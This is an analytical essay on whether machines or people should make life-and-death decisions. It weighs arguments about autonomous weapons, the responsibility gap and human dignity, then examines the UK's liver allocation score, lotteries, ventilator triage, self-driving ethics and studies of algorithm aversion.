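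Heyns could accept part of this reply, because he required deliberation somewhere in the process leading to an attack, but not before every shot. He gave the example of a weapon that enters a building and attacks one particular commander, where the alternative is to bomb the building and kill the civilians inside. He thought this could count as meaningful human control, because a person had identified the target and the weapon would strike soon afterwards in a confined space. This makes his position more plausible but less demanding. If a person has to consider the attack but not everyone who dies in it, an officer who studies the town carefully and sends in the robots for an hour may come close to meeting the requirement.

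The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher also doubted that autonomous weapons pose a special threat to dignity, in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016). Amanda Sharkey writes in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018) that he treated dignity as a short list of individual rights, such as the right not to be severely humiliated. He worried mainly about civilians, since soldiers know what war involves and may be able to opt out, although many conscripts would dispute that. The dread of living under the threat of unpredictable weapons may be severe enough to violate civilians' dignity, but remotely piloted drones can cause the same dread.

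A better version of the objection is about what using a machine expresses. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, imagines a university that sends an autonomous robot into a derelict building to exterminate disease-carrying vermin. Few people would mind, but using the same method on people seems to treat them as vermin too.

Kahn accepts for the sake of argument that killing fighters with autonomous weapons expresses contempt for them, but he thinks this matters less than protecting civilians. In his example, an officer in a just war has to capture a position. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, while very accurate autonomous weapons probably would not. He argues that contempt does not in itself stop anyone from living a self-directed life, whereas attacks on civilians leave them injured or dead. Kahn concludes that dignity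 permits the officer to use the machines, and even requires it if capturing the position would prevent atrocities.

Kahn's ranking seems right when the fighters would die either way. Using a robot also probably does not always express contempt, since that depends on the army's reasons. An army shows contempt if it sends robots because it thinks enemy lives are not worth a soldier's time, but not necessarily if it sends them because they kill fewer civilians.

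Sharkey agrees that autonomous weapons violate dignity on several understandings of the word, but so do other weapons, and people disagree about what dignity means. She therefore advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone. She is most convinced by the argument that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants and will probably remain unable to. But that argument doesn't apply to the robots in the test case, which is the problem Rosert and Sauer anticipated.

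The dignity objection probably identifies a real wrong. Most people would find it bleak for software to choose who dies on a battlefield, and the comparison with artillery shows only that war already contains similar wrongs. But avoiding this wrong would mean letting 50 more civilians die in order to change how the fighters are killed. Those civilians have dignity too, and it is hard to see how letting them die would show more respect for dignity.

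### The chance of mercy

Heyns also argues that autonomous weapons remove the victim's hope of mercy, because no human being has to find the attack warranted. At present, an attack needs that human judgment as well as the law's permission. In December 1943, for example, the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a crippled American bomber and escorted it to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross.

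In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) describes a similar argument of his own, that people cannot revise a decision to kill if a machine replaces the person who would deliver the force. The argument is strongest for weapons that nobody can recall, because a supervisor with a working radio link could still change the decision if there were time.

Mercy affects the number of deaths as well as their meaning. Suppose the soldiers would also have spared 30 fighters whom the robots kill. If all lives count equally, the robots save only 20 lives instead of 50. But people can also be crueller than their orders, and an army can build some restraint into a machine, for example by programming it to hold fire on anyone walking away. Sharkey notes a suggestion that because robots do not need to protect themselves, they might wound fighters instead of killing them. An army could not program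 an act like Stigler's, which no rule had anticipated. Losing such acts matters, but they are too rare to outweigh the lives of 50 civilians.

### Killing for the right reasons

Bradley Strawser's principle about protecting soldiers from unnecessary risk appeared earlier as an argument for autonomous weapons, but he has also helped make a case against them. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Strawser imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. A state whose people mostly belong to that group invades his country, so he enlists. He obeys every rule of war and kills only lawful targets, but out of hatred.

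Most people would think there is something wrong with what a soldier does if he kills from bad motives, and would rather send one with decent motives, even if the same people died. Purves and his co-authors think the same about a sociopath who kills lawfully but doesn't care about anyone's life. They argue that a machine, however accurate, is at best like the sociopath, because it cannot act for moral reasons, or perhaps for any reasons.

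The obvious reply is that the commander's reasons are enough. We don't judge a guided missile by its motives, and Defense One calls it a category mistake to judge machines by a capacity they lack. A defender of the objection can answer that the robots, unlike a missile sent to a chosen target, select people the commander has never considered.

The commander may have a reason for a general order but none for some of the deaths that result from it. One fighter in the town is shooting from a window. The commander ordered the robots to stop people who do this, so there is a good reason to shoot him even though the commander doesn't know he exists. Another fighter is sitting beside a dying friend with his rifle across his knees. The law may permit an attack on him and the order may cover him, but the commander might have seen no point in killing him. A soldier might shoot him too, but could also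 notice that killing him was unnecessary.

The commander's reasons are therefore enough in the cases the order was meant for, but may not be enough in others. Better software would reduce the number of those other cases, for instance by recognising when a fighter poses no threat. The remaining objection is a preference for well-motivated killers over machines with no motives, and Purves and his co-authors accept that other considerations can outweigh it. This preference could decide between two equally accurate forces, but it is much too weak to justify 50 civilian deaths, especially as armies cannot guarantee their soldiers' motives either.

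### Bearing the moral weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) makes a related argument about judges and doctors. She relies on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect people are owed simply because they are persons. She thinks that when a court sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, the person deserves a decision from somebody who appreciates what it means for that particular life. Somebody has to endorse the decision and bear its moral weight, even if an AI system would have reached the same conclusion.

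Susienka is concerned about more than responsibility for mistakes. A court run by AI might treat all defendants alike, but no judge would have recognised any of them as an equal in a vulnerable position. She also thinks delegation harms the people who delegate. Judges who have to impose a sentence themselves keep asking whether the law is fair, and citizens who leave hard choices to machines may stop feeling responsible for their society.

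One of her supporting claims is too strong. She writes that we can learn nothing about any individual case from probability, and that people deserve a judgement about themselves instead of a report about people like them. But a judge who thinks a defendant will probably flee is also generalising from earlier defendants. The judge can respond to unusual facts that a model ignores, but that is an advantage in accuracy. Recognition must have some value apart from accuracy to count against a machine that is more accurate overall.

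Susienka excludes weapons from her argument, partly because combat often leaves no time for a person to take over. The duties she describes also come from relationships, such as a doctor's with a patient, and a soldier has no comparable duty of care towards an enemy. Her argument therefore applies poorly to a firefight. It applies better to officers who spend days compiling a list of named people to kill, because they are deciding about individuals and have time to consider each one.

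Even when a rule requires an officer to approve each target, it cannot make the officer care. The Israeli officer who described spending about 20 seconds on each target was formally making the decision, but it is doubtful that he bore much of its moral weight. An army that wanted its officers to show recognition respect for the people they target would have to give each officer fewer cases and more time, which would add to the burden of human control.

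Susienka does not treat the loss as decisive. She accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and that people who expect human judges to be biased may prefer a machine. The people affected can therefore, in some cases at least, waive their claim to a human decision. The army cannot ask everyone in the town, but most residents would presumably give up a soldier's recognition to halve their risk of being killed.

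### Who answers for the deaths?

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article on machines that learn. People normally blame a machine's maker or operator for the harm it does, because they assume one of them controls it and can predict its behaviour. Matthias argued that this assumption fails when the machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned since it left the factory. It then seems unfair to blame either of them, and there may be nobody else to blame.

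Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Nothing has malfunctioned. Sparrow considered three candidates for responsibility and rejected them all:

- **The programmers** may have warned the army that the machine could choose the wrong targets. Once it makes its own choices, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their adult children do.
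- **The commander** did not order the attack. The more the machine decides for itself, the less the commander's orders determine what it does.
- **The machine** cannot be responsible, because responsibility implies that punishment is possible, and a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished.

Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he concluded that using autonomous weapons is unethical. His principle also forbids the robots in the test case if nobody can fairly be held responsible for what they do.

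The responsibility gap appears only for machines that fall between simple weapons and full moral agents. If the aircraft is simple, it is a defective or badly used weapon, and the people who built or used it may be negligent. If it is a full moral agent, it could itself be to blame. Sparrow compared the machines in between to child soldiers, who act for themselves but are not fully responsible. The comparison partly weakens his argument, because people do blame the adults who send children to fight.

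**Blaming the commander.** Leveringhaus argues, roughly, that those who deploy an autonomous weapon bear more blame than the idea of a responsibility gap implies. They cannot know exactly what it will do, but they know it may do something unforeseen, and they choose to expose others to that risk. If the risk was unreasonable, they acted recklessly and deserve blame. In military law, the doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders answerable for subordinates' crimes that they should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine fits robots awkwardly because a robot cannot commit a crime, but the underlying moral idea still applies to those who deploy them.

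Leveringhaus adds that states can be responsible when no individual is. When Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without permission and shot Afghan civilians, the United States compensated the victims even though he had acted outside the chain of command. The compensation shows that a state can answer for deaths it did not order, though it does not settle who was to blame.

**Tolerable error rates.** Even if an army tests its robots thoroughly and limits their use, one may still kill a child. If the risk was reasonable, there may be no one who deserves blame, including the commanders. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that this need not make the weapon wrong. Engineers build bridges to a standard that allows a tiny chance of collapse. If the regulator set a sensible standard, the builders met it and the users respected the limits, a collapse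 may be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller think the important question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. Above all, it must not put civilians in more danger than human soldiers would.

The robots in the test case easily meet that condition. The analogy is imperfect because people who cross a bridge benefit from it, while the town's residents may gain nothing from the army's victory. But without the robots, the residents would face soldiers who are twice as dangerous.

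A speaker quoted by the Global Campus of Human Rights asked who would answer for a computer's errors if people made targeting mistakes 40% of the time and computers 10%. Over 100 decisions, the computer would make 30 fewer mistakes, but there might be no one to answer for the 10 it did make. In practice, people often aren't held accountable for human mistakes either. In December 2021, the Pentagon announced that it would not punish anyone for the Kabul strike. Heyns thought accountability matters even if armies often fail to achieve it, as long as it is possible in principle. It does matter, because the prospect of punishment can restrain people and gives bereaved families something to demand. But it is much harder to believe that it matters more than avoiding 30 of the 40 mistakes.

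**Accepting responsibility in advance.** Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that people could close the responsibility gap with a "moral gambit", in which those who design or deploy a weapon hope it does nothing terrible but agree beforehand to accept moral responsibility if it does. They thought this might be acceptable for non-lethal systems, within limits, but not for lethal ones. The personal essay on ICRAC's website goes further, calling a commander's advance acceptance of responsibility for unforeseeable violence "a mere pretense of responsibility".

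The essay is right that agreeing to take the blame does not make someone guilty. A minister who resigns over a department's mistake may have done nothing wrong, but still has to explain what happened and has a strong incentive to prevent such mistakes. Accepting blame in advance for an autonomous weapon can create the same duty and incentive if the person who accepts it has the rank to refuse the deployment and knows enough to judge it, much as the tracing condition requires.

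Madeleine Clare Elish warned in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. The autopilot had disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors and paid less attention to the automation that had left them unprepared. The Army board that recommended reprimanding a Patriot officer in 2003 similarly focused on the individual.

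A rule that someone must always answer for a robot's mistakes could therefore make things less fair, if armies complied by putting a junior operator in front of a screen. To avoid this, armies would have to assign responsibility to the people who approve the design, buy the weapon and decide where to use it, which would be slow and unwelcome but possible.

The responsibility gap is therefore a reason to put conditions on autonomous weapons. It is a reason to forbid them only if every wrongful death must have someone to blame, and soldiers' honest mistakes already cause wrongful deaths for which nobody is to blame. Leveringhaus also points to a tradition in the ethics of killing in which the main question is whether the target is liable to attack. On that view, killing a fighter can be permissible even if nobody could be held responsible for it.

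### Is halving civilian deaths enough?

Heyns considered a version of the test case. He supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons even though he accepted that people, perhaps very many, could die as a result. He pointed out that human rights law prohibits torture even if it would save lives, and limits mass surveillance even if it would stop terrorist plots. In his view, the right to life protects a dignified life, not just biological survival.

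Heyns conceded that a rocket kills in the same way whether a person or a computer launches it. This weakens the comparison with torture, which would work if a machine did something terrible to its victims that a soldier did not. Surveillance is a closer comparison, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Heyns wrote that the value of privacy rules out surveillance beyond a certain point, which suggests weighing privacy against safety, at least up to that point.

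In the test case, the robots kill 550 people in total and save 50. If machine killing adds a further wrong to each death, that wrong outweighs the lives saved only if it is more than 50/550, or about 9%, as bad as the death itself. If the robots killed only 10 civilians, the figure would be 90/510, or about 18%. Someone could reasonably believe that the wrong is that serious. But most of it would be done to the fighters, while all the extra deaths from avoiding it would be civilian deaths.

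Real armies would usually have other options. If the robots do better because their software recognises civilians, the army could put the same software in soldiers' weapons and let it block shots but not fire them, so that a person would still decide on every killing. If the robots do better because they can wait before firing, which was Arkin's main point, remotely controlled robots could wait too, as long as the radio link held. If such an arrangement would save nearly as many civilians as full autonomy, even a modest concern for dignity or responsibility is enough reason to prefer it.

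The test also covers only one battle. Sharkey cites the argument that leaders will start wars more readily if they need not risk their own soldiers, and Heyns feared that people who leave the killing to machines will have less incentive to prevent war. If robots halved the civilian deaths in each battle but led armies to fight three times as many, civilian deaths would rise by half. Nobody knows how large this effect would be. Better accuracy would not remove it, and could strengthen it by making each war easier to justify.

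## When is human judgement or a lottery better than an algorithm in medicine and rescue?

An army may kill fewer people if it gives up an autonomous weapon, but a hospital with one liver and several patients who may die without it must still choose who gets it, with or without an algorithm. The main alternatives to an algorithm are a doctor's judgement, a committee, a queue and a lottery. If the alternative works less well than the algorithm, more patients die.

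### How a score ranks patients

Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, has used a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score to allocate most livers from donors who die of brain injuries. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the NHS considered three goals: treating the sickest patients first, to keep deaths on the waiting list low; treating those likely to live longest afterwards, to get the most years of life from each liver; or a mixture of the two. It chose the mixture, giving priority to patients who would gain the most extra life from a transplant.

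For each new liver, the formula estimates how much of the next five years each patient would live with that liver and how much without a transplant. The difference determines the patient's score, and the highest scorer gets the first offer. In this invented example, three patients could use the same liver:

| Age | Years lived in the next five, without a transplant | Years lived in the next five, with one | Five-year gain | Lifetime gain |
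|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 12.3 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 18.5 |
| 30 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 27.0 |

Under the formula, the 62-year-old gets the liver. If the formula counted whole lifetimes, the same patients would be ranked with the 30-year-old first and the 62-year-old last.

A reasonable defence of the five-year ranking is that the 30-year-old can probably survive until another liver arrives. Suppose the 62-year-old has a 20% chance of getting another liver in time if passed over. Treating the 62-year-old first then gains more years of life in total if the 30-year-old's chance of getting a later liver is above about 64%. But a patient who ranks low today will probably rank low next month too, so the 30-year-old's chance may be much smaller.

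### The dispute over younger patients

In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues discuss Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis whose story the Financial Times reported in 2023. She found out about the algorithm's score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it, could not override it and had no appeals process to offer her. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

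A patient group warned the NHS in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that a five-year limit understates what younger patients gain. The developers chose five years because they had no data for a longer period.

Researchers later modelled the score for 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh. Patients aged 60 or over had a median score of 1,317, compared with 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although the two groups were equally ill by standard measures. The formula predicted similar survival after a transplant for both groups. Nearly all the difference came from its prediction that the older patients would die much sooner without one.

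The formula also wrongly predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without cancer, and for about three years it rarely gave cancer patients a liver. The developers had built separate models for the two groups from different records, which made the error hard to spot. They revised the formula in 2022.

None of this shows that doctors would do better by themselves, and Narayanan and his co-authors don't recommend abandoning the algorithm. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years. But the previous system also used a formula, which measured how ill patients were. The new score was also introduced alongside a switch from regional to national sharing, so either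 change could have caused the fall in deaths.

The later record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 10–11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list before the scheme, and between 6% and 12% did afterwards, depending on the year. Under the new scheme, younger patients waited 156 days longer than older ones, according to NHS figures quoted by TechInformed. They had also waited longer before 2018, according to agediscrimination.info, so the score did not create the gap.

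A committee reviewed the scheme in 2025. Its draft proposed a score based on need, an end to the unadjusted use of age, and an appeals process. PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic bile-duct disease, supported all three proposals in its *NLOS*. The review had moved on to implementation by the end of that year, according to Manas (2025) in *Medical Director Bulletin*. An appeals process seems a better use of human judgement than having a doctor approve every offer, because it directs attention to cases where somebody has reason to think the formula is wrong.

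Simple rules can cause similar problems without any prediction. Until December 2026, children in the UK ranked behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and they waited five times as long as adults. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) describes how pressure from doctors and families led to a change in the rule.

### Doctors and committees

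Doctors still choose the recipients of many donated livers in Britain. When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, the nearest transplant centre receives the offer and its doctors pick the patient. These donors account for about half of the livers offered but only about a quarter of transplants, because many of the organs are unusable. PSC Support calls this a lifeline for some of its members, because doctors can use it to help patients whom the score disadvantages.

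The same freedom can allow bias. In the United States, the organisations that recover kidneys may bypass the official queue if they expect a kidney to spoil before anyone accepts it. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found socioeconomic differences among the patients who receive these kidneys.

The best-known committee met in Seattle in the 1960s. Belding Scribner, a doctor there, had made long-term dialysis possible in 1960, but the city's centre could treat only a handful of the people with failed kidneys. Doctors ruled out those who were medically unsuitable. The committee, seven local people including a minister, a banker and a housewife, then chose among the rest.

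Shana Alexander described the committee's work in *Life* magazine in 1962. Its members considered income, education, marital status, occupation and future potential, and one took a businessman's church work as a sign of good character. David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier wrote in 1968 that such accounts showed "the bourgeoisie sparing the bourgeoisie". Congress largely ended the need for these choices in 1972 by extending public insurance to most people with kidney failure.

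A committee today might use some of the same criteria. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the American public to imagine helping a hospital set rules for allocating kidneys. Twelve thought it relevant whether a patient had dependents, and six would have considered serious crimes. When asked to choose between the patients in the same two pairs, participants split 14 to 6 on one pair and 12 to 8 on the other. Four changed their minds during the interview about what mattered. A patient's chances with such a committee would therefore depend partly on who its members were and how long they discussed the case.

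### Queues and lotteries

First come, first served requires no judgement of anyone's worth and is easy to understand. But it favours patients who get an early diagnosis, know where to go and can travel. In a pandemic, it would also give every ventilator to the first people to fall ill, even if later patients had a much better chance of recovery.

A lottery gives no advantage to well-informed people. The ethicist James Childress argued for random selection in 1970, partly in response to the Seattle committee. He thought that once doctors have ruled out patients whom treatment would not help, the rest have an equal claim to it, and that giving them equal chances respects this claim better than comparing their value to society.

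Choosing by lottery has a precedent in rescue. In 1842 an American court convicted a sailor, Alexander Holmes, of manslaughter for helping to throw passengers out of an overloaded lifeboat. The judge told the jury that those aboard should have drawn lots, except for any sailors needed to handle the boat.

The case against lotteries is that patients often differ in their chances of survival. Suppose two patients need the same ventilator and neither can survive without it. The table gives the number of survivors for every 100 such pairs. In the weighted lottery, a patient who is four times as likely as the other to survive with the ventilator is four times as likely to get it.

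| Chances of survival with the ventilator | Better prospects first | Coin toss | Weighted lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 80 | 50 | 68 |
| 55% and 45% | 55 | 50 | 50.5 |
| 50% and 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In the first row, tossing a coin saves 30 fewer people per 100 pairs than always treating the patient with the better chance, which is far too many lives to lose for equal chances. Even the weighted lottery saves 12 fewer. In the second row, the coin saves only five fewer, and that assumes doctors can tell which patient has the better chance. If their score identifies the right patient 60% of the time, using it saves 51 people per 100 pairs, just one more than the coin. Lotteries therefore lose the fewest lives where scores are least reliable or the patients' prospects are almost the same.

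New York State's 2015 ventilator guidelines follow this logic. They use the SOFA score, which adds up ratings of how badly six organ systems are failing, for a total between 0 and 24. Adults who need a ventilator and score 7 or less have the highest priority, those with 8 to 11 come next, and those above 11 do not get one. If there are too few ventilators for everyone in a band, the guidelines call for random selection. A triage officer applies the rules so that doctors don't have to choose among their own patients.

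The broad bands group patients with 5 and 6 points together, since a one-point difference doesn't clearly mean better prospects. But the score still has to be fair at the boundaries between bands. Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues found in 2021 that SOFA overestimated the risk of death for Black patients and underestimated it for white patients, so some Black patients would have been placed in a lower-priority band than they should have been.

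The British liver scheme also includes a lottery. It has a separate list for patients with unusual conditions, whose benefit the score cannot measure well. A random draw sends 10% of the livers available for non-urgent adult patients to this list, where waiting time counts instead of predicted survival. The draw avoids comparing the two groups using a score that suits only one of them. Over seven and a half years, it assigned 491 of 4,910 livers to the separate list.

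Lotteries can also help show how well a treatment works. Douglas White and Derek Angus suggested in 2020 that hospitals allocate scarce Covid drugs by lottery, partly because winners could then be compared with losers, as in a randomised trial. It is harder to learn this from records of ordinary decisions, because doctors may have chosen to treat the patients they expected to do best.

The philosopher John Taurek went further than most defenders of lotteries, arguing in 1977 that if you can save either one stranger or five, you may toss a coin, because none of the five stands to lose more than the one does. Tossing a coin saves three people on average, while always choosing the larger group saves five. Few people accept Taurek's argument, and a coastguard's decision to follow it would be hard to defend to the families of the five.

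### Unavoidable accidents on the road

Self-driving cars that cannot avoid hitting someone raise some of the same questions. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The rules put human life above animals and property, and they strictly prohibit choosing between potential victims based on personal features such as age or sex.

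The commission also forbade trading victims off against one another, but allowed general programming that reduces the number of injuries. These positions are easier to reconcile before a journey than during an accident, because when engineers write the software, nobody knows who will be in danger, and a rule that reduces injuries lowers the risk for everyone. The commission added that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't. A car carrying five passengers should therefore not save them by swerving into someone on the pavement.

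The commission thought no one could write an ethically unquestionable rule for true dilemmas. A court can forgive a driver who made a terrible choice in an instant, but it does so after considering the particular case, and the commission did not think engineers could turn such judgements into a general instruction.

Public opinion differs from the German rules. In the Moral Machine experiment, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) collected about 40 million decisions about imaginary crashes from people around the world. Participants generally preferred to spare the young, which the commission had prohibited.

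Objecting to a liver score that disadvantages young patients is consistent with forbidding cars to favour young people. A surgeon can use age as evidence of how much good a transplant will do, and the patient who misses out dies of a disease. A car that steers towards an older pedestrian kills someone who might otherwise have been safe. The car also has to guess people's ages from a glimpse, when it would usually do better to brake.

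### Hard choices

More data will not settle whether to give the liver to the 30-year-old or the 62-year-old. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, explains why using the philosopher Ruth Chang's work. Chang argues that two options can be "on a par". This is a fourth possibility, in addition to the three that people usually assume: one option is better than the other, worse, or equally good.

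Kozlovski gives the example of choosing between working as an accountant, which offers security, and as a musician, which offers artistic pleasure. Suppose neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, an extra $500 a year would make accounting the better choice. It usually doesn't, so they were not equal. The liver case may be similar. If it is unclear whether to help the patient who is about to die or the one with more years to gain, an extra month of expected life for either will not settle the choice.

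Chang thinks that when options are on a par, people can create a new reason to choose one by committing to it. Someone who chooses music becomes a person who puts art before security. Kozlovski argues that an algorithm could easily produce an answer in such cases, but that people who accepted it would give up the power to shape who they are. He applies the same argument to societies, including when they decide whether to prioritise the worst off or those who would benefit most.

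This is a good argument for having people choose the aim of an allocation scheme, but a much weaker one for having a doctor choose each recipient. A musician's commitment governs the musician's own life, but a doctor who commits to helping the young has given older patients no reason to accept the result. Different doctors would also make different commitments, so treatment would depend on the hospital. A society can commit once, in public, and use a formula to apply that decision. It could also commit to a lottery, because giving equal chances to patients who are on a par is itself a choice about what matters.

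The liver scheme did not fully meet this standard. People chose its general aim, but the five-year limit, which strongly affected who received livers, came from the data that happened to be available. Narayanan and colleagues worry that formulas make it easy to adopt a utilitarian ethic, which seeks the greatest total benefit, without a democratic decision.

### A right to a human decision?

Some lawyers think people should have a right to have a human decide their case. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq finds no justification for a general right of this kind. He considers whether it would make decisions more accurate, let people take part and hear reasons, or ensure that officials treat them as individuals, as well as whether harm to third parties could justify it. He would usually prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

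Sarah Meredith's case mostly supports Huq. Her main complaints were that nobody could explain the score, that she could not challenge it and that it ignored most of the life she stood to gain. A doctor applying the same five-year rule would not have helped her. But calibration is not enough, because a formula could predict five-year survival perfectly and still neglect younger patients. The right would therefore have to let people challenge what the machine measures as well as how accurately.

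Many people want a person involved. In the kidney interviews, 13 of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. Keswani and colleagues write that most thought a human should make the final decision, although they list only six participants for that point. One participant feared that AI would remove empathy from the decision. Another liked the idea of letting a computer do "the cold math" to avoid feeling guilty. Susienka takes nearly the opposite view, that somebody ought to bear the moral weight.

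### Handing over only the clear cases

People can decide some cases and leave others to an algorithm. An October 2026 study by Pollack and colleagues tests a system that decides the clear cases and passes the rest to people. The system decides only whether a kidney should leave the standard queue because it is likely to go to waste there, not who gets it. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the US are never transplanted.

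The system estimates the chance, p, that one of the first 100 offers will lead to an acceptance. The researchers treated leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the queue as twice as bad as needlessly bypassing the patients at the front. The expected costs are then:

Cost of staying in the queue = 1 − p

Cost of leaving the queue = 0.5p

These are equal when p is two-thirds, so a kidney should stay in the queue if its chance is higher than that. The system uses two sets of readable rules, each of which estimates a range for p rather than a single value. A rule set recommends an action only if its whole range lies on one side of two-thirds. The system defers if both sets abstain or if they disagree.

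On 21,574 past cases, the system settled 93.5% and deferred the rest. It also flagged 70% of the better-quality kidneys that had gone to waste. When both rule sets recommended the same action, they matched what had happened to the kidney 85% of the time. When only one made a recommendation, the system still acted on it, but was right only about 58% of the time. A more complex model, standing in for human reviewers, was right on 70% of the deferred cases. The system therefore decided some of its hardest cases itself. If it had deferred those too, it would have settled 79% of all cases.

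Nobody has yet shown that people would do better on the deferred cases, because no people took part in the test. But the design uses human judgement sensibly. People decide how bad it is to waste a kidney compared with bypassing the queue, and experts can check 113 rules instead of thousands of kidneys. In a trial audit, an AI agent suggested reversing eight of the rules, mostly because recent research indicates that kidneys with a certain kind of injury work better than doctors used to think.

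### Speaking for patients who cannot

The right decision about resuscitation depends mainly on what the patient would have wanted. Relatives speaking for an unconscious patient get this wrong in about a third of cases, according to research cited in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), and some patients have no one to speak for them. In the study, 15 people trained an AI agent on their preferences. The agent's choices matched theirs 86.7% of the time across five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life.

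That looks better than the relatives' record, but the tests are not equivalent, because the participants were well enough to explain themselves and had just told the agent what they cared about. A real patient might have done so ten years earlier and been ill twice since. Some participants imagined the agent as a proxy whose decisions a human would have to approve, while others wanted it to help them think or to defend their wishes in a family dispute. Using it as evidence of the patient's wishes seems the safest of these uses for now, since a doctor can compare its account with what relatives remember.

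### Earning less supervision

Utah is testing a way to reduce human review in stages. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

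This arrangement is sensible for acne creams because mistakes are usually mild and a doctor can correct them. The numbers of patients would be far too small for decisions that can kill. If 500 patients came to no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about one in 170, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients with no serious harm.

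Checking individual decisions can also miss a fault in the rule itself. A reviewer checking a sample of British liver offers would have found that nearly all went to a very ill patient with the highest score. Only someone who compared age groups, or asked why the formula stopped counting survival after five years, would have seen the disadvantage to younger patients.

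## How much extra risk do people accept to keep a human in charge?

Many people want a doctor, a driver or an officer to decide even when they know that an algorithm makes fewer mistakes. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. The same people may also rely too much on a machine's advice, which is called automation bias, and still not want it to decide. The most useful experiments tell participants how often the person and the machine succeed, so anyone who still prefers the person despite a lower success rate knowingly accepts some extra failures.

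### Objections to machines that do well

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of Americans and Canadians recruited online, usually about 240 per study. In most of them, some participants read about a person making a life-and-death decision and others read about a computer making it. They then rated how acceptable it was for that person or computer to decide, from 1 to 5. For life-and-death decisions in a car, a human driver averaged 4.33 and a computer program 2.80, a gap of 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. The gap for parole decisions was about the same size.

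Participants might have expected the computer to decide badly, so later studies told them the outcome. In one, either a colonel or a computer ordered a missile strike on a terrorist in a crowded suburb of Baghdad. Some participants read that the missile missed him and killed four children, and others that it killed him and slightly injured a few bystanders. Participants rated both the colonel and the computer higher after the good outcome, but they still rated the computer much lower, at 1.90 against 3.53 across the two outcomes. In another study, a risky operation saved a child from paralysis. Participants still preferred the doctor to the computer, though by a smaller gap of 0.6 standard deviations.

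These results don't show that people would object to a reliable machine, because a participant could be glad that the child recovered and still think the computer would get the next case wrong. Bigman and Gray's last study addressed this by telling participants the success rates. When the doctor and the computer both succeeded 75% of the time, only 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer succeeded 95% of the time and the doctor 75%, 72% chose the computer. The other 28% preferred the doctor, who would fail in 20 more cases out of every 100.

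This effect appeared only when the comparison was obvious. In a second version, about 400 participants each rated only the doctor or only the computer, after reading that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. Raising the success rate to 95% made no clear difference to the ratings. This version is closer to ordinary life, where people hear about a driverless car's crash but not about the crashes human drivers would have had in its place.

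Bigman and Gray trace the aversion partly to the belief that making a moral decision requires a mind that can think and feel. Participants rated the computers as somewhat able to think and almost unable to feel, and these ratings statistically explained much of the gap in acceptability. Giving the computer an expressive voice and having it describe its emotions barely reduced the aversion. People were more willing to let the computer give advice. Of 100 people asked about the child's operation, 64 wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor to decide without it, and 4 wanted the computer to decide.

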